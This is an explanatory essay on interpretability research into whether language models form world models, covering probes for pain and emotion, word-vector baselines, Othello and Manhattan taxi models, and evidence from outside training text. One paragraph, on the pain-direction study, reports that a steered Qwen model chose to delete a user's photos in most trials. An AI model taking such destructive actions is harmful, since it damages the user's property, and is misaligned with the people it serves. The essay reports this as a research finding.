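Researchers have used decoding to draw similar inferences about feelings, where a mistake could affect how people think about AI welfare. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain, including injury, grief and humiliation, and five are controls, including fear and harmless bodily sensations. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain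 sentences, then removed the patterns that varied most among the controls.

They scored the direction by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence lies further along it than a randomly chosen control, so guessing would give 0.5. On held-out sentences in natural language, the models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Barenholtz built the same kind of direction from averaged word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88, while the best method based on keywords and other surface features had reached about 0.73. Word vectors did much worse at telling pain from intense pleasure, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas every language model could distinguish the two.

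The claim that the direction concerns pain specifically, not distress in general, rested on its small overlap with the fear direction, with an average cosine of 0.12. But the pain direction is computed by subtracting the controls, which include the fear sentences, and this subtraction removes much of the overlap. Tagliabue and colleagues found this themselves when they rebuilt both directions against neutral sentences and the cosine rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found nearly the same change in GloVe, from 0.05 to 0.61.

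In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues tested static vectors themselves and confirmed the separation, at 0.84 to 0.88, but argued that word vectors don't reproduce other properties of the direction. Their main example uses 420 short conversations, including some in which a user abuses the model and others in which the user is suffering. In the language models, abuse of the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. In four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to +0.30.

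Tagliabue and colleagues also rewrote 60 of the conversations so that the user aimed the same words at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". Scores on the pain direction fell in at least 22 of the 25 models for each type of abuse. Since nearly all the words stay the same, vocabulary can't explain much of the drop. The models' activations must reflect who is insulting whom, which depends on context. This isn't evidence that the models feel pain, and Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations alone can't distinguish the model's own pain from the pain of whoever is speaking.

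They also have causal evidence, which a static baseline can't test. When they added the pain direction to the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, in 75% of trials it chose to delete the user's photos instead of pressing a switch connected to nothing. It did so in 13% of trials with a random direction and 0% with no added direction. The pain direction therefore strongly affects behaviour, but these may not be effects of pain, because the steered model pressed a free pain-relief button less often than the unsteered one.

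Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using short stories written to convey each emotion. Their prompt forbade the writer to use the emotion's name or its synonyms, so that the directions would capture the emotion itself and not the word for it. This control is weaker than it seems, because people also use certain other words when they write about despair, for example, and those words remain in the stories. In their example for "desperate", a man has lost his job, faces arrest and has been left by his wife. The words "arrest", "job" and "wife" in one paragraph already narrow down the likely emotion a good deal.

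The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used a replication set covering 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors assigned stories on new topics to the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. He then built directions from the vectors for the 12 emotion words, without using any stories, and these were right 28% to 33% of the time. Stories about desperation cannot use the word "desperate", but its static vector can still identify them because it is close to the vectors of words that usually accompany it.

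He found the same in ordinary writing. In a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, word vectors had an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. After he removed every comment containing an emotion word or one of its synonyms, about a quarter of the total, the AUC fell by only about 0.01.

Other researchers have since adopted the same protocol. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses stories that two smaller models wrote without naming the target emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) uses stories by Claude and limits its conclusions to emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction". Sofroniew and colleagues also have a better test, which changes a single quantity and keeps the wording almost the same. Averaged word vectors would differ little between versions of the text, so a good result would be harder to attribute to vocabulary.

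### Why word counts produce circles and maps

None of this explains why counting words should produce a map in the first place. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical answer. They begin with a table that records, for each pair of words, how much more often the two occur near each other than chance would predict. The entry for words i and j is

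M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

where P(i, j) is how often the pair occurs within a short stretch of text and P(i)P(j) is what chance would give. The entry is 0 for an unrelated pair. Programs such as Word2Vec approximately choose vectors whose products reproduce this table, where the product of two vectors means multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results.

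The theory's main assumption is that, for words such as months, years or places, the entry for a pair depends only on how far apart the two are in time or space. March and April would then have the same entry as August and September.

As an invented example, the entries for the four seasons could be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. By the formula, a season would then occur with itself 3 times as often as expected by chance, neighbouring seasons would occur together about 1.7 times as often, and opposite seasons about 1.2 times as often.

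| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. It is a standard result that a table with this property breaks down into waves. The strength of the wave that completes k cycles a year is

λ(k) = 1 + cos(πk/2) + 0.2 cos(πk).

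This gives strengths of 2.2 for a constant (k = 0), 0.8 for a wave with one cycle a year (k = 1) and 0.2 for a wave that changes sign every season (k = 2). The yearly wave has a cosine and a sine version, each with strength 0.8. A season's coordinates are the heights of these waves at that season, multiplied by √(2.2/4) ≈ 0.74 for the constant, √(2 × 0.8/4) ≈ 0.63 for each yearly wave and √(0.2/4) ≈ 0.22 for the k = 2 wave.

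| | Constant | Yearly cosine | Yearly sine | Flipping wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0.74 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0.74 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The product of winter and spring is 0.74² − 0.22², or about 0.5, matching the first table. For winter and summer it is 0.74² − 0.63² + 0.22², or about 0.2. The constant is the same for every season, so it drops out when we compare them. The yearly pair then puts the seasons on a circle of radius 0.63, in calendar order, although the first table contains only co-occurrences. The flipping wave bends the circle alternately up and down, and the paper's corresponding figure for the twelve months is labelled "Calendar Pringles".

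Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curve in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that, for those years, how often two years appear together no longer depends only on how far apart they are. Places form a curved sheet. For the 48 contiguous American states, a table based only on the distances between them predicted broad patterns much like those in Wikipedia word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The match is only qualitative, and for Gemma the researchers set aside the strongest pattern, which followed the number of tokens in a state's name.

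The theory also explains why linear probes work on such curves. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves makes the approximation closer. But it holds only over the range where the tester fitted the weights, which may be why probes fail on held-out continents. Suppose one coordinate of a place's vector is sin(x), where x is its true position. Between −0.5 and 0.5, sin(x) is nearly equal to x, so a probe fitted there will be accurate within that range. But it will put a place at x = 2 at about 0.9. If the model's map is a curved sheet, a linear probe can fail on a held-out continent even when the sheet has every continent in the right place.

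### Removing the links between months

If the circle of months came simply from sentences such as "open from March to October", removing the links between months should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia. Their abstract says they removed all sentences in which two months occur together, but according to the appendix, they instead set every entry in the table that links two months to the level expected by chance. The two edits differ slightly, since deleting the sentences would also affect the months' links with other words.

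They then computed new vectors of 1,000 numbers each for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They left "May" out when choosing the axes because its other meaning distorts its vector. The products between the month vectors also came close to the entries the researchers had erased.

This happens because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more with "August". The erased entries are 144 of the table's 625 million, and so many of the rest reflect the seasonal pattern that compressing the table into 1,000 dimensions restores it. In a smaller version of the test, ten seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

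Karkada and colleagues formalise this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many observed ones. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a favourite time t(i), and its probability rises and falls around it:

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t(i))),

where g is highest at zero and falls away on both sides. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives a table in which each entry depends only on the gap between two words' favourite times. So the theory's main assumption about distance follows from a simpler one, that the time of year affects what people write.

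### Can a pattern be in the text and about the world?

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as evidence against the view that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted their results but rejected their argument, writing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Barenholtz's comparison shows that superficial statistics account for much of what Gurnee and Tegmark found, but this does not establish that the representations are about text and not about the world.

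A pattern in text can also be about the world, if something in the world caused it. On the latent-variable account, this is true of the months. "Ski" and "December" occur together in northern newspapers because there is snow in December, while Australian papers pair "December" with "beach" because the seasons there are reversed. A vector computed from these associations therefore carries information about the seasons as well as about how people write.

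This argument is limited because the mathematics needs some variable that orders the words, but that variable need not be physical. British spelling helps a probe estimate longitude because of how English spread and who publishes in it, which are facts about the world but not about where places are. Word counts from a long enough series of novels could even yield a good map of an invented country. The geometry alone is therefore not enough to determine what a circle or a sheet reflects, and someone also has to find out what produced the co-occurrences.

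Marcus's objection also holds in a narrower form. A circle of months can get its shape from the real seasons without being used to compute anything. Static word vectors contain the circle, but they don't compute which month comes five months after November. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models do use circular representations for sums of this kind. If so, part of what a language model adds to word counts is a way to use the structure in them, which R² can't measure.

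Barenholtz argues only that decoding accuracy on held-out items can't settle whether language models have world models, and his numbers support this. He recommends reporting every probe result beside the result from static vectors for the same items, and asking whether the model's lead comes from finer sorting or a different kind of structure. He also suggests testing items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names suggest. For example, a story could place a fishing village called New Lagos on the coast of Norway, although the name is associated with West Africa.

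## What do models trained on a world with known rules show?

Most of the tests on real places and dates rely on answers that people compiled, often in the encyclopedia the model trained on. A program that plays a board game or generates routes through a street map can supply both the training sequences and the answers. It calculates the true state after every move, so the answers don't depend on anyone's description, and the training sequences contain no copied mistakes. The rules also determine how each intervention should change the output. Nobody could calculate this for the edit that moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires.

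### Editing an Othello board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell whether a move is legal, a player has to know the current colours of whole lines of discs, and some of those discs may have flipped several times.

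Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as C5, with no board, colours or rules. On new games, the model's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games.

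They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but a small neural network used as a probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of neural network probe was wrong about 25% of the time on a model with random settings. The trained model seemed to represent the board in a form that a weighted sum could not extract.

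Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly on the Othello model because they were trained to label discs as black or white. The model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a disc's label changes when the turn passes to the other player. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time.

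To see why probing for "black" and "white" failed, suppose one number in the activation, m, is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another, t, is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t gives that product, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the model has recorded the board. A poor probe score can therefore mean that the tester chose the wrong labels for information the model does have.

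A good probe score is also ambiguous, because the moves determine the board and a flexible probe could in principle compute some of it from a plain record of the moves. To help rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one square was a different colour, then checked whether the model's predictions matched the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If only the probe had been computing the board, there would be no reason to expect the model's predictions to match the altered one.

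They compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, and counted both wrong predictions and missed moves. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. Each wrong prediction also means a missed move, so this is about one wrong prediction in every 17 cases. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have relied on a memorised game for these boards, because no game in its training data passed through them.

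Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. They also found that, from about the midpoint of a game, the model sometimes computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predicted moves correctly at that stage, which suggests that the model uses both the board and shortcuts.

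In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways.

### A street map with impossible streets

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. Every column is a legal choice until it is full, so a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without storing anything about the board.

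Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a taxi ride's origin and destination, followed by its turns as compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the streets' lengths, and one on random walks. All three models chose a legal next turn nearly every time, and a probe recovered the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

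The researchers then tested whether the models treated equivalent situations alike. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal for both. In the compression test, a pair of such routes passes if every continuation the model accepts after one route is also one it accepts after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations. It measures how many of the continuations that should be legal after only one route are accepted by the model after only that route.

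| Training routes | Number of rides | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with constant detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 51% |

The last column comes from a detour test. At each step, there was a 75% chance that the researchers would replace the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a possible route to the destination. For the model trained on shortest routes, even a 1% chance of a detour at each step cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and a 10% chance cut it to 6%.

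Vafa and colleagues also rebuilt the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their program kept the intersections in their true positions and drew a new street only when no real street matched a turn in the route. It also limited how long the new streets could be. The resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

Even if a model had a perfect map, the map rebuilt from its routes could look strange if it sometimes wrote down the wrong turn. To check for this, the researchers took correct routes and relabelled turns at random as often as the model made errors. The map rebuilt from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered Manhattan's street map. This control assumes that a model with a good map would make its mistakes at random, which later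 work on the same model gives reason to doubt.

### What a model brings to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a different kind of test, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some patterns over others when the examples don't determine the answer. The tester trains the model further on a small new task and observes how it generalises, rather than fitting a predictor to its activations.

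For Othello, the tester gives every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the model on a few games with the labels of their boards. The labels are arbitrary, so nobody can say what the right answer is for a board that was not among the examples. But a model that generalises by board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same board. Write φ(x) for the board after game x, and m(x) for the model's answer after training on one small set. Over many sets of labels, the probe measures

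respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Both are needed, because a model that outputs 1 for every input respects state perfectly without distinguishing any states. In the published scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with random weights, given the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning Othello had not made the model more likely to use the board in other tasks. Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to treat different boards as the same if they had the same legal moves. A model they trained to output the whole board often produced one with some wrong squares but the correct set of legal moves.

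Their best-known result concerns planets. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predictions found a different law for each sample of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a learner the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law.

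That comparison is somewhat unfair because the transformer was trained only on positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so anyone would struggle to work out the force from the path alone. This may explain part of the failure, but it doesn't apply to the Othello result.

The Othello result is compatible with the editing experiments because they measure different things. The edits show that a model uses its representation of the board to choose its next move. The inductive bias probe tests whether further training on another task will build on that representation. The model needs the legal moves for its output, so they may be the easiest thing for it to reuse on a new task, even when it also represents the full board.

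### The map inside the taxi model

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas replied to the taxi study in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the activations of the random-walk model, whose routes had produced the impossible streets. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction for that intersection. They then located the taxi on held-out rides by finding the direction that most closely matched the model's activations. At the best layer, this method gave the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

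That number adds little to the dispute, because Vafa and colleagues had already recovered the current intersection from the same model with 99% accuracy. The new evidence is that the model uses these directions. In the "teleportation" test, the researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. They let the taxi arrive at one, subtracted that intersection's direction from the activation, and added the direction for the other. The model then chose the correct move from the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used the directions of randomly chosen intersections. Across a larger set, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, and more than half the time for 94%.

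They also tested whether the model represents the streets between intersections. They inserted one intersection's direction, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. Separate probes predicted where a move would lead from intersections they had not been fitted on, and were right 89.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the model represents a connected street map, though it is less complete than the evidence for the intersections.

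The intersection directions predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, higher than any result from Llama-2. But Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses those coordinates. It could drive without making an illegal move by using a network of connections instead.

To choose among legal moves, the model relies on a "goal compass", a circular pattern in its activations whose angle tracks the direction from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of about 18 degrees. Setting the compass to a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way. Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but on the longest trips it reduced the share of taxis reaching their destination from 94% to 23%. The model's knowledge of the streets is therefore separate from its ability to head for a destination.

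The model has a good map but still produces impossible streets because it has to fit 4,516 intersection directions into a part of the activation with only a few hundred effective dimensions, so the directions overlap. Researchers call this overlap superposition. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so a signal for one also registers at about two-thirds strength for the other.

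Suppose the taxi is at intersection A, and B is A's nearest neighbour in this sense. A signal of strength 100 for A also gives B a reading of 67. If noise adds 20 to B's reading, A's reading is still higher, at 100 to 87. But if the signal for A drops to 40, B's reading is 27 plus the same 20, or 47, which is higher than A's. The model then proceeds as if the taxi were at B, and may choose a turn that doesn't exist at A.

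The model's signal for its position becomes weak when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions, because the typical training ride starts nine moves from its goal. In the rides used to rebuild the map, that distance was typically 32 moves. When Beckmann and colleagues generated rides of that kind, 5.4% of positions met both conditions, and they produced 57% of the failures. Removing the noise just before illegal moves reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. These mistakes follow a pattern, so the earlier control, which relabelled turns at random, could not have reproduced them.

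Many of the taxi model's confusions between intersections do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. This looks like the grouping by legal moves that Vafa and colleagues had counted against their Othello models. Despite this grouping, the taxi model can still tell individual intersections apart.

The compression test also measures something other than what its designers intended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's activations represented both taxis at the correct shared intersection. The failures came later, when the continuations led into the kinds of rides the model handles badly. When the researchers lengthened the continuations but kept the same opening routes, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

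This means the badly drawn map of Manhattan was not evidence that the random-walk model lacked a good internal map. The finding that the model is unreliable still holds. In the detour test, it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides and completed only 63.1%. Adding the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the completion rate to 71.9%, but the researchers had to supply the correct position themselves.

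Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about the other two taxi models still looks right despite the reply. The same method located the taxi reliably at only 12.7% of intersections for the model trained on shortest routes, and at 17.1% for the one with altered street lengths.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a model as having recovered a world only if it can generate every valid sequence and no invalid ones, and the random-walk model fails that standard. This matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the taxi. Beckmann and colleagues ask which parts of the world the model represents and how well it uses each of them, which matters more to someone studying what the model has learned. They also argue that the match between the map and the city, together with the model's use of it, meets two conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation.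 It is still disputed whether such a match is enough for a state to be about something.

### Working out a location that nobody states

The taxi model was trained only on directions. In other experiments, researchers further train a model already trained on human text, using scattered facts, to test whether it can combine them to infer a location not stated in any one of them.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and well-known cities. The hidden city was Paris, and the same training covered São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos under similar labels. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures the model had memorised.

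When asked afterwards which city the label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time. It also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The new training data contained no statements about food, and the model had to answer without written reasoning. When the researchers skipped the extra training and put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead, the model essentially failed. It had therefore probably worked out the locations during training rather than when answering.

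Unlike the probes on Llama-2, this is evidence that the model used what it knew about geography, since it combined the new distances with existing knowledge and acted on the result. But it could have done this without an internal map, by remembering roughly how far Paris is from many other cities and matching the new list to those distances despite the noise. The model had also learned from ordinary text where Sydney and Cairo are, so only the link between the label and the city was new.

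Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, avoided both problems by inventing a city. They scattered 1,024 places with meaningless names over a grid 100 kilometres on each side, and trained a small Qwen model on sentences that gave the distance and bearing between pairs of places but no coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model estimated the distances between the other pairs with an average error of 0.11%. A probe fitted to some of the places predicted the coordinates of others with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres before the training.

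Ordinary word association can't explain this map, because the training data paired places regardless of how close they were. The numbers beside a name could still roughly indicate its position, since a place in the south-west corner will mostly appear with bearings to the north and east. But locating a place to within about a kilometre requires combining the distances and bearings with the names they refer to.

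The model was less dependable on the roads. After training on shortest routes, it gave the exact best route for 83.6% of new pairs of places that had appeared in training only as the start or end of routes to other places. When the researchers changed the road at one important step, its next choice was a usable road only 11.9% of the time. It recovered better at junctions where many training routes had turned. The researchers took these results to mean that its understanding of the road network was fragmented, much as Vafa and colleagues had concluded about Manhattan. They may be right, but Beckmann's analysis shows that the same behaviour can come from a good map that the model uses badly, and nobody has examined the Qwen model's internals to find out which explanation is correct. The training also destroyed the model's general language ability, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary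 chatbot could hold such a map while keeping its other abilities.

### From random moves to human prose

These experiments disprove the general claim that a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence can learn only surface patterns. The Othello and taxi models learned and used hidden states that no training example stated. The experiments don't show that a model trained on human prose does the same for a real place such as Lagos.

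One reason for doubt is that random play and random walks cover the state space far more evenly than people do when they have a purpose. Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that this model treated most openings leading to the same board as if they led to different ones, and that it failed immediately when they forced it into unusual moves. The model trained on random games did well on both tests. It had 20 million games for training, compared with only about 112,000 championship games, so quantity explains some of the difference. The taxi results suggest that variety matters too. Training on 31 million nearly shortest routes produced a far worse map than training on 91 million random ones, and hardly a better map than training on 2.9 million shortest routes.

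Human prose is more like the championship games because of its reporting bias. This evidence suggests that a language model's picture of the world should be good where text describes the same things in many different ways, and patchy elsewhere.

Prose also has no complete list of legal next sentences. If a researcher edits a model's internal representation of Lagos to place the city 200 kilometres further north, some answers should clearly change, such as its distance from Abuja, but it's unclear whether answers about its climate, port or history should change too.

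Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which was trained on human text, with puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the order. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was only 0.21. As in the taxi dispute, the low score might reflect a poor representation of the seating or poor use of a good one, and outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4's activations to find out which.

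As a more tractable intermediate step, Li and colleagues suggested studying language models whose ordinary training text includes game transcripts. Researchers could then edit such a model's internal representation of the board and still know exactly which moves should follow, even though the model had also learned from prose.

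## What evidence lies outside the training text?

A program can calculate the correct state of an Othello board, but a city's location has to be looked up. Gurnee and Tegmark took the locations of world places from Wikipedia, through DBpedia. They filtered the places by page views, which probably increased the overlap with Llama-2's training text, because other websites are more likely to have copied facts about popular places. The news headlines have a similar problem, because web copies of an article usually print its date near the headline.

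### When agreement is evidence

Take Eskby again, the invented town whose latitude an old gazetteer may have misprinted. Suppose we are 90% sure that the encyclopedia's figure is right, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a probe on a model then returns the same figure. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(match | figure right) / P(match | figure wrong).

If the model learned from people who had measured Eskby's position themselves, it might match a correct figure 80% of the time and a wrong one only 2% of the time, since it would have to make the same mistake by chance. The likelihood ratio is then 40, so a match raises the odds that the figure is correct from 9:1 to 360:1, and we can be 99.7% sure of it. But if the model learned the figure from the encyclopedia, it will match 80% of the time whether the figure is right or wrong. The ratio is then 1, and a match leaves us 90% sure, as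 we were before.

A tester usually doesn't know which case applies. If s is the probability that the model and the answer key share a source, then

P(match | figure wrong) = 0.8s + 0.02(1 − s).

| Chance of a shared source | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the figure after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 94.6% |
| 100% | 1 | 90% |

Even a 10% chance of a shared source cuts the ratio by about four-fifths. Testing a second model that trained on the same encyclopedia doesn't restore the ratio.

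The coordinates of a well-surveyed city such as Lagos are reliable even if they come from a source that is also in the training text. A shared source therefore weakens the claim that the model is accurate less than the claim that it inferred the city's position from scattered descriptions. The model may instead have learned the position from a page that states the coordinates. Its answer would match the coordinates in either case, so a match doesn't show how it learned them.

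### Answers that nobody could have copied

The safest evidence is a measurement that nobody published before the model's training ended. Later events and discoveries also work, but only if they can't be inferred from older records. A county's population changes little from one year to the next, so a model could match a new census by repeating an old one. A fair test would compare the model's accuracy with that of the last published figure, or ask the model about the change.

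When authors mention a substance but never discuss a particular property of it, laboratories and simulations can supply that property. Archaeologists know where an object was dug up even if nobody can read the writing on it.

An independent answer still doesn't show that the model did anything difficult, because a simple method might have predicted it too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each probe score against a floor, which is what chosen simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what all the available input can predict. The score then becomes

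share of headroom = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the ceiling is 0.9, an R² of 0.6 is two-thirds of the way from the floor to the ceiling when the floor is 0, but only a quarter of the way when the floor is 0.5.

The ceiling matters when testing on new kinds of data. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and then tested them on noisier ones. The probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in R² doesn't by itself indicate a worse representation. Tests on future events also need to account for the ceiling, because past text never fully determines what happens next.

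### Predicting new materials

*Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) used static word vectors to search for new thermoelectric materials, which turn a difference in temperature into electricity. The researchers trained Word2Vec on about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018, then ranked compounds by how similar their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric". Some compounds ranked high even though no abstract mentioned them alongside that word or related terms, and the researchers treated these as predictions.

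They first compared the ranking with a database of power factors calculated from quantum mechanics. The power factor is one component of thermoelectric performance. The database included 7,663 compounds that appeared in the abstracts, but never in connection with thermoelectricity. The ten highest-ranked of these had an average power factor of 40.8 microwatts per square kelvin per centimetre, compared with 11.5 for all 7,663 and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

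Leakage is unlikely here because the abstracts had not connected these compounds with the property. But ten compounds is a small sample, and calculated power factors are only a rough guide to those measured in the laboratory (rank correlation 0.31).

The word vectors predicted measured power factors better than those calculations did, with a rank correlation of 0.59 across 83 materials. But researchers had already measured these materials and may well have praised the good ones in the abstracts. Although the laboratory values are more accurate than the calculated ones, they are therefore more likely to have leaked into the training text.

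Tshitoyan and colleagues also trained separate vectors on the abstracts available before each of 18 cutoff years, from 2001 to 2018, and listed the 50 most promising unstudied compounds for each cutoff. On average, these were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in the literature as thermoelectrics within five years. They were only three times as likely as a random material with a non-zero calculated band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. The band gap requirement therefore accounts for a good part of the advantage.

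This test also measures what researchers chose to study, which may differ from what works. If chemists choose candidates because they resemble known thermoelectrics, the vectors could predict the chemists' choices without predicting performance. At least one prediction did match performance. CuGaTe₂ ranked in the top five using only abstracts from before 2009, and it became one of the best thermoelectrics known after its publication in 2012. Two others in that top five attracted interest eight or nine years after the cutoff, and the remaining two were still unstudied when the paper came out.

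This tests the representation directly, because the ranking comes from the vectors, with no probe fitted to labelled materials. It also shows that static vectors, the baseline in Barenholtz's comparison, can reflect facts about the world that were not in any of the abstracts.

### Locating inscriptions that nobody can read

After helping to map American cities from newspaper text, Louwerse worked on the undeciphered script of the Indus Valley Civilization. Its inscriptions are around 4,000 years old and average fewer than five signs. In *Archaeology Through Computational Linguistics*, Recchia and Louwerse report that statistics of the signs on artefacts of known origin accurately predicted the relative locations of archaeological sites. They then estimated where four sealings of unknown origin most likely came from.

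The true locations come from excavations, so the method could not have copied them from an encyclopedia entry. Simple counts of each site's most common signs might still recover much of the map, because nearby sites may have traded with each other or shared habits of writing. Recchia and Louwerse also think the statistics reflect historical interactions.

No language model was involved, so the result is evidence about text. Geography can leave traces in sequences of signs even if nobody was writing about geography. The estimates for the four sealings remain untested, because nobody knows where the sealings were found.

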